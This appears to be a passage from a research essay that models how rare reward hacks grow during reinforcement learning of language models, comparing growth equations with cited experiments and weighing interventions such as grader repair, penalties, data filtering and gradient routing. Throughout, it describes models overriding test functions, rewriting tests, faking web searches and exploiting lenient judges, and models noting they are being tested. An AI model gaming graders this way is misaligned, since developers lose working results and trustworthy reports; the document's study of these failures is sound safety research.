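Here σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reward rises fastest when σ_R is largest, and levels off at the pass@k ceiling, the reward the model would earn if it always gave the best of k attempts.

The alignment expert's reward had separate components for different principles, such as accuracy and instruction following. The company fitted κη on a single run and used it to predict how much each component would gain in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction from the pass@k ceiling alone. The equation therefore accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains, while the ceiling alone accounts for 21%.

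This result is weak evidence about rare behaviors, because the reward equation has no factor that slows them down. Suppose 0.1% of attempts at a problem pass. The reward equation predicts that half will pass after about 1.5/κη updates. The Beam equation, with passing as the behavior, predicts about 32/κη. When half the attempts pass, the speeds predicted by the two equations differ only twofold, so a good fit on common outcomes cannot show which equation is right for rare ones. The runs also came from the development of one model, and many probably shared data and starting checkpoints, so they are not 318 independent tests.

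### Forecasting and suppressing misbehaviors

In a separate test, Reflection AI applied the behavior equation to faults that its graders could detect. Using the same κη and only measurements from before training, it predicted whether each fault would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Predicting direction is easier than predicting speed because it requires only the correct sign of g.

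The company used these forecasts to choose data filters and reward changes. The faults it names are heavily templated answers and unnecessary markdown formatting. In the equation, a filter lowers a fault's starting frequency, and a reward change alters its g.

Suppose unnecessary headings add 0.05 to the reward and the within-group standard deviation is 0.2, so g is 0.25. Adding a penalty of 0.1 changes g to −0.25. If half of all answers have such headings when the penalty is added, the equation predicts that this share will fall to 10% after about 27/κη updates and to 1% after another 190/κη. The decline slows as the headings become rarer, because the trainer can only penalize headings that appear in sampled answers.

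Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that removing unwanted behaviors from the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers) often works surprisingly poorly. The filtered data can therefore be a poor guide to how often a behavior occurs when reinforcement learning begins, so a developer would have to measure that frequency again in the fine-tuned model.

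When training the agentic expert, Reflection AI used a judge model to examine code that had passed its tests. Code flagged as a hack earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. If the judge catches a share c of otherwise successful hacks and never flags honest code, hacks earn 1 − c on average. Honest attempts earn their pass rate, q, so g is negative only when c exceeds 1 − q. The judge must therefore catch more than 20% of hacks on problems that honest attempts solve 80% of the time, and more than 80% on problems they solve 20% of the time.

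Reflection AI updated the judge's instructions during the run as new hacks appeared. The report does not give hack rates over time, so readers cannot compare them with the equation's predictions.

### What measurements before training can miss

A few dozen groups are too few to measure a rare hack. In 36 groups of 16 rollouts, or 576 rollouts in total, a hack with a frequency of 0.1% has a 56% chance of never appearing. If it appeared once, its estimated frequency would be 0.17%, and the estimate of g would depend on a single reward. Formatting faults are common enough to avoid this problem.

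The equation also assumes that a behavior's g stays at its initial measured value. But g changes with honest success, as discussed earlier, and also depends on which tasks are in the training mix. Beam's alignment expert trained on some tasks that required it to question a simulated user for missing information, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI reduced this by adding two graders. One penalized unnecessary content, and the other penalized withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Someone who measured g only on ordinary conversations could have missed the source of the habit.

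Starting checkpoints with the same average score can improve at different rates. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be more concise and less templated. The model's initial score for conversational quality stayed the same, but it improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. In the reward equation, a wider initial spread of rewards could explain the faster improvement. If the rewriting instead changed how strongly each update affected the model, κη would need to be refitted.

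*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the update at which hacking becomes dominant without carrying out the planned run. It similarly found that a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took substantially longer to reach that point than one that rarely hacked. The timing also depended on the training recipe, including the prompts, their order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts.

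Starting frequency alone was also a poor predictor in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which tracked how quirks learned from fine-tuning data changed during the later training of Tülu 3, an open model. Some became more common and others less common, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. They suggest looking at which features the preference data favored. That would supply the missing g in the Beam equation.

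### A hack that started at 0.09%

Reflection AI cites a controlled experiment as an example of how much a behavior's frequency can change. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen 3 4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The grader called the function `run_tests()`, which the model could replace with its own version. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

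Before training, the model replaced the test function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Wong and colleagues then ran GRPO for 200 updates with groups of 16, and the model began to hack regularly after about 80 to 100 updates. On separate test problems, the trained models passed only by cheating in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

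This record shows a rare hack taking over, but in a small model rather than a production run. The onset alone is not enough to determine which growth equation applies, because each equation has a free learning rate. The steepness of the rise would be more informative. If the behavior reached 50% at update 90, its rise from 10% to 90% should take about 56 updates under the replicator equation, 14 under standard GRPO's equation with the hack as the only way to pass, and 2 under the Beam equation with a constant g.

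Wong and colleagues also compared two ways of using a hack detector. One penalized flagged answers, and the other, called screening, left them out of the update. With a perfect detector, penalties kept hacking near 0%, but under screening it rose slowly to 0.9%. The Beam equation predicts that a behavior with no advantage or disadvantage stays at its starting frequency. Hacking rose under screening because answers that solved the problem *and* replaced the test function still earned reward and became more common.

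With imperfect detectors, most runs either avoided hacking or reached hack rates of 40–60%. Penalties based on a detector with 90% accuracy gave an average hack rate of 15% across three seeds, but only one seed learned to hack, so a forecast of the average would not have described any of these runs well.

### Rates from other developers

Reinforcement learning does not always change behavior this much. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Their scores were very similar across safety tests, including one that measured how often a model cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm. This is consistent with the Beam equation if the later training neither rewarded nor penalized the tested behaviors. However, such tests might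 miss a hack that exploits one particular training environment.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) covers part of the capabilities training of OpenAI's o3. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low, which could mean that hacks were rare at the start, that they seldom earned reward, or both.

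OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more complete history of a harmless verbal habit. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage the optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem, so in effect the words had a positive g.

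The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though only the Nerdy condition was rewarded. For a rare behavior, equal proportional growth means nearly equal growth in log-odds, as would happen if the two conditions shared a logit.

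The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which a model's answers become examples for later training. In the Beam equation, this loop raises the next model's starting frequency. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

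Very low rates are hard to predict even after training has finished. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's new models answer real user messages from earlier deployments to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. One behavior was "calculator hacking", a reward hack that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A forecast of growth during training would face the same kind of error if the starting frequency were measured under conditions that differ from the training run.

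## What a low starting rate implies for a hack

To forecast whether a rare hack will take over during a planned run, a developer needs to know the hack's starting frequency, its selective advantage and how its growth depends on its frequency. The last of these affects the forecast most, and few experiments have measured it at low frequencies.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an audit finds no hacks in 3,000 answers. If the true frequency were 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would miss the hack about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000). The audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the frequency is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of answers, if all of them are clean, so a bound of one in a million takes 3 million clean answers.

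A training run samples far more answers than a typical audit. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. A run of that size would contain about 100 instances of a one-in-a-million hack even if training never made the hack more common.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces a given behavior. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the paper can forecast them for up to a thousand times as many queries as it tested. However, the forecasts are for a finished model in use, and reinforcement learning changes the probabilities.

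Importance sampling estimates how often a model hacks by drawing answers from a substitute model that hacks more often, then reweighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* considers using such estimates to judge whether a run is likely to produce a hacking model. But many different texts can carry out a hack, and a substitute that writes only some of them will usually give too low an estimate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behavior. In that comparison, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling the original model to collect real examples and then fine-tuning on them.

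### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer has watched a behavior with g = 1 grow from 5% to one half in 100 updates. That observation determines the learning rate η in each growth equation. For the softmax equation with constant g, the takeover formula gives ηgT = 24.8 for a 5% start, so η is about 0.25. The developer wants to forecast the growth of a hack with g = 2, the value if honest attempts passed 20% of the time.

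| Growth equation | Takeover from p0 = 0.001 | Takeover from p0 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, constant g | 2,040 updates | 20,200 updates |
| Replicator | 117 updates | 156 updates |

The softmax and replicator forecasts differ 17-fold at the higher starting frequency and 129-fold at the lower one. Errors in the inputs matter much less than the choice of equation. If the true g is half the estimate, both forecasts double. If the hack is three times rarer than estimated, the softmax forecast roughly triples, while the replicator forecast rises by only 19 updates.

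Both equations fit the observed growth from 5%. They differ only below that rate, where the softmax equation predicts slower growth for rarer behaviors. At a rate of 0.1%, the hack's log-odds rise by about 0.0005 per update under the softmax equation and by 0.059 under the replicator equation.

The choice of equation also determines how large an audit has to be. With 1,024 rollouts per update, a run of 100 million rollouts has about 98,000 updates. Under the softmax equation, a hack must start at a rate above about 1 in 48,000 to reach one half by the end of the run, and ruling out a rate that high takes about 145,000 sampled answers with no hack. A hack that starts at one in a million would become only about 5% more common. Under the replicator equation, the same one-in-a-million hack would take over within about 240 updates, and no practical audit could rule out every dangerous starting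 rate.

### Measuring the growth law

A direct test would track the hack while it is rare and plot how much its log-odds grow per update against its frequency, with both axes logarithmic. If g is constant, the replicator equation gives a flat line and the softmax equation gives a line with a slope of 1. Standard GRPO gives a slope of one half if the hack is the only way to pass and groups are large enough to contain it regularly.

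In the worked example, the replicator equation predicts that the hack will double from 0.1% to 0.2% in about 12 updates, while the softmax equation predicts almost no change. A developer could test this by sampling 20,000 answers before those updates and another 20,000 after. The first sample should contain about 20 hacks. The second should contain about 40 if the replicator equation is right, or about 20 if the softmax equation is. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise from 20 to 40. The prompts must stay the same, because a different mix could change g.

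The existing evidence is incomplete. Hochberg simulated a small neural network in which a rare form of cheating had become the highest-reward action on some tasks. With plain gradient steps, the cheating took a median of 250 updates to dominate those tasks when it started at a frequency of 1%, and 18,450 when it started at 0.1%. This is an even larger increase than the softmax equation predicts. With the Adam optimizer, it took an average of 100 updates from 1%, 275 from 0.1% and 775 from 0.01%, or about 2.8 times as long for each tenfold drop. Each Adam average comes from only two runs.

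If we apply that factor of 2.8 to the worked forecast and assume that doubling g still halves the time, the forecast becomes about 290 updates from a starting rate of 0.001 and 800 from 0.0001. The network had only eight hidden units and a handful of actions, so Adam may help rare behaviors less in a language model, where each weight's gradient combines many prompts.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides a comparison in a real language model. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run. The last three columns below are predictions, scaled so that each equation matches the result for "forgotten".

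| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Observed updates to 50% | Replicator | Standard GRPO, word as the only source of reward | Softmax, constant g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at update 100) | 29 | 88 | 431 |

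Standard GRPO's equation fits the three rarest words best. This makes sense because the prompt had no other constraints, so the word was probably the only thing that made rewards differ. The starting frequencies are uncertain, though. All are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 answers, and a single appearance is compatible with any true frequency from 0.004% to 0.87%.

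Prime Intellect concludes that no rarity threshold is safe, but it tested nothing rarer than "Tuesday". Rarity can still protect a run of limited length from a hack. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two settings where the model did not learn to exploit a rewarded quirk within the usual training time, probably because the quirk was uncommon there.

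In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", that some judge models accept as correct solutions to math problems. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 such patterns at different rates, then trained it with GRPO using a judge as the only source of reward. A pattern's "exposure" is its starting frequency times the judge's acceptance rate times the number of rollouts per update. In all 12 main runs where the model began to exploit a pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of those runs.

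The time until exploitation began was almost inversely proportional to exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic axes. Lyu and colleagues count exploitation as beginning when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers has risen by five percentage points. With that threshold, the softmax equation implies a slope of about −1.2 and the replicator equation about −0.5 for patterns that start between 1% and 4% and always fool the judge. This favors the softmax equation, but only for fairly common patterns. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 accepted answers per update, or 0.75% of rollouts, took off within the 300 updates.

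None of these results supports using the replicator equation for rare hacks or justifies relying on the slow forecast. Until someone measures growth from a starting rate of 0.1% in the planned training setup, a few hundred updates is a plausible takeover time for the hack in the worked example.

### What could make a hack grow faster

The forecast assumed that honest attempts pass 20% of the time. On prompts that no honest attempt solves, group size caps a rare hack's advantage. At the same learning rate, a hack that starts at a rate of 0.001 would need about 1,080 updates to take over with groups of 16, and about 570 with groups of 64. *SimHack* likewise found in coding runs that sampling more rollouts per prompt can make hacking appear earlier.

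Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, and in none on easy problems. Early in training, the judges that were easiest to fool accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A pattern accepted 50% of the time would therefore be accepted more often than the average answer on the hard problems, but less often on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, which could account for some of the difference.

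Prime Intellect found a similar effect when it rewarded the word "silver" alongside a visible writing task. The word reached 50% after 38 updates when an answer had to pass every visible check to earn the task reward, which almost none did. It took 77 updates when answers earned partial credit on seven checks and the model could still improve. "Silver" also spread faster when the visible task was so easy that every answer passed. In both of the faster cases, the task reward hardly varied within a group, which gives the word a larger g.

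A related behavior can also raise the rate of a rare hack. Suppose that, because of shared weights, the hack's log-odds grow half as much as those of the behavior in the worked example. By the time that behavior reaches 50%, the hack has risen from 0.1% to 0.43%. Even if the transfer then stopped, the hack would need only about 480 more updates, for a total of about 580 instead of 2,040.

*SimHack* estimates such effects between prompts with a simulator that learns from a few training runs how reinforcing a hack on one prompt changes hacking on the others. The simulator identified some prompts as especially likely to start the spread. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median time for the hacking rate to reach one half in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. The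 amount of transfer probably also depends on the model. In fine-tuning experiments in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a tendency to hack spread from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

Earlier training can raise p0. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic task in which the model writes both a solution and the code that tests it. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. During the reinforcement learning that followed, several models that had not hacked before began to hack within 100 updates, and one reached a hack rate of 96%.

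The share of hacks in the data is only a rough guide to p0. When another team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same data with the same settings, the model hacked in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning began.

### Comparing interventions by what they change

The worked forecast also shows which interventions depend on the growth equation.

| Intervention | Quantity changed | Takeover, softmax | Takeover, replicator |
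|---|---|---|---|
| None | p0 = 0.001, g = 2 | 2,040 updates | 117 updates |
| Filter the starting data | p0 falls to 0.0001 | 20,200 updates | 156 updates |
| Use prompts that honest attempts solve 80% of the time | g falls to 0.5 | 8,160 updates | 469 updates |
| Repair the grader so that the hack earns nothing | g falls below zero | Never | Never |

Lowering g slows the hack by the same factor under both equations, but lowering p0 helps a lot under one and hardly at all under the other. So if the developer knows about the flaw, fixing the grader is the safest choice. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, making the test file read-only would stop the model from earning reward by rewriting the tests.

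Repairing only one loophole can leave others open. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern in two runs, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 updates later. Their exposure score could help developers decide which loopholes to repair together. But the score predicts only which pattern takes off first, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

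When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hacking example from the data before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the problems correctly, more than under any other intervention they tried. Filtering requires a reliable check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed dataset. It cannot remove a hack the model already knew from earlier training or prevent the model from discovering one later.

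Removing unsolvable prompts lowers the average g across the dataset. Suppose honest attempts never pass on 10% of prompts and pass 80% of the time on the rest. With groups of 16, a rare hack that works everywhere gets nearly half of its growth from the unsolvable prompts, and removing them makes takeover take about 1.7 times as long. This filtering should happen before training, because once hacks pass on an unsolvable prompt, its pass rate makes it look solvable. A filter based on 16 attempts would also remove some hard but solvable prompts, since a prompt with a 5% success rate yields no passes in 16 attempts 44% of the time.

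Penalties also lower g, but if the detector is imperfect, they leave the variants it misses with an advantage.

Gradient routing uses a hack detector without changing the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) adds two sets of new neurons, "retain" and "forget", to each layer of a frozen model. Samples that the detector flags as hacks update only the forget set, while all other samples update both. The model also trains on a separate task with only the retain set switched on, so that it learns to work without the forget set. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

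This method lets the hack grow during training. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B on the *Countdown-Code* task, the detector recognized only one of several kinds of hack, and the full model used that kind in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the forget neurons reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the task that did not allow hacking, the model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets of neurons learned from every sample, deleting one set left a hack rate of about 22%, so most of the benefit came from the routing itself.

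Routing may also lower g for hacks that the detector misses. Flagged hacks keep their reward and become common, which raises the group's average reward and shrinks the advantage of other hacks. But if nearly all rollouts become hacks, the trainer has no honest solutions left to reinforce. Ward and colleagues also warn that useful skills can end up in the forget neurons, and that deleting these neurons may not remove an undetected hack if it has little in common with the detected ones.

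In the main experiment, the hacks that the detector recognized made up 2% of answers when reinforcement learning began. A hack that started at 0.1% would initially give the forget neurons about a twentieth as many flagged samples. Whether the forget neurons could learn the hack before undetected variants changed the retain neurons would depend on how quickly the detected and undetected variants grew.
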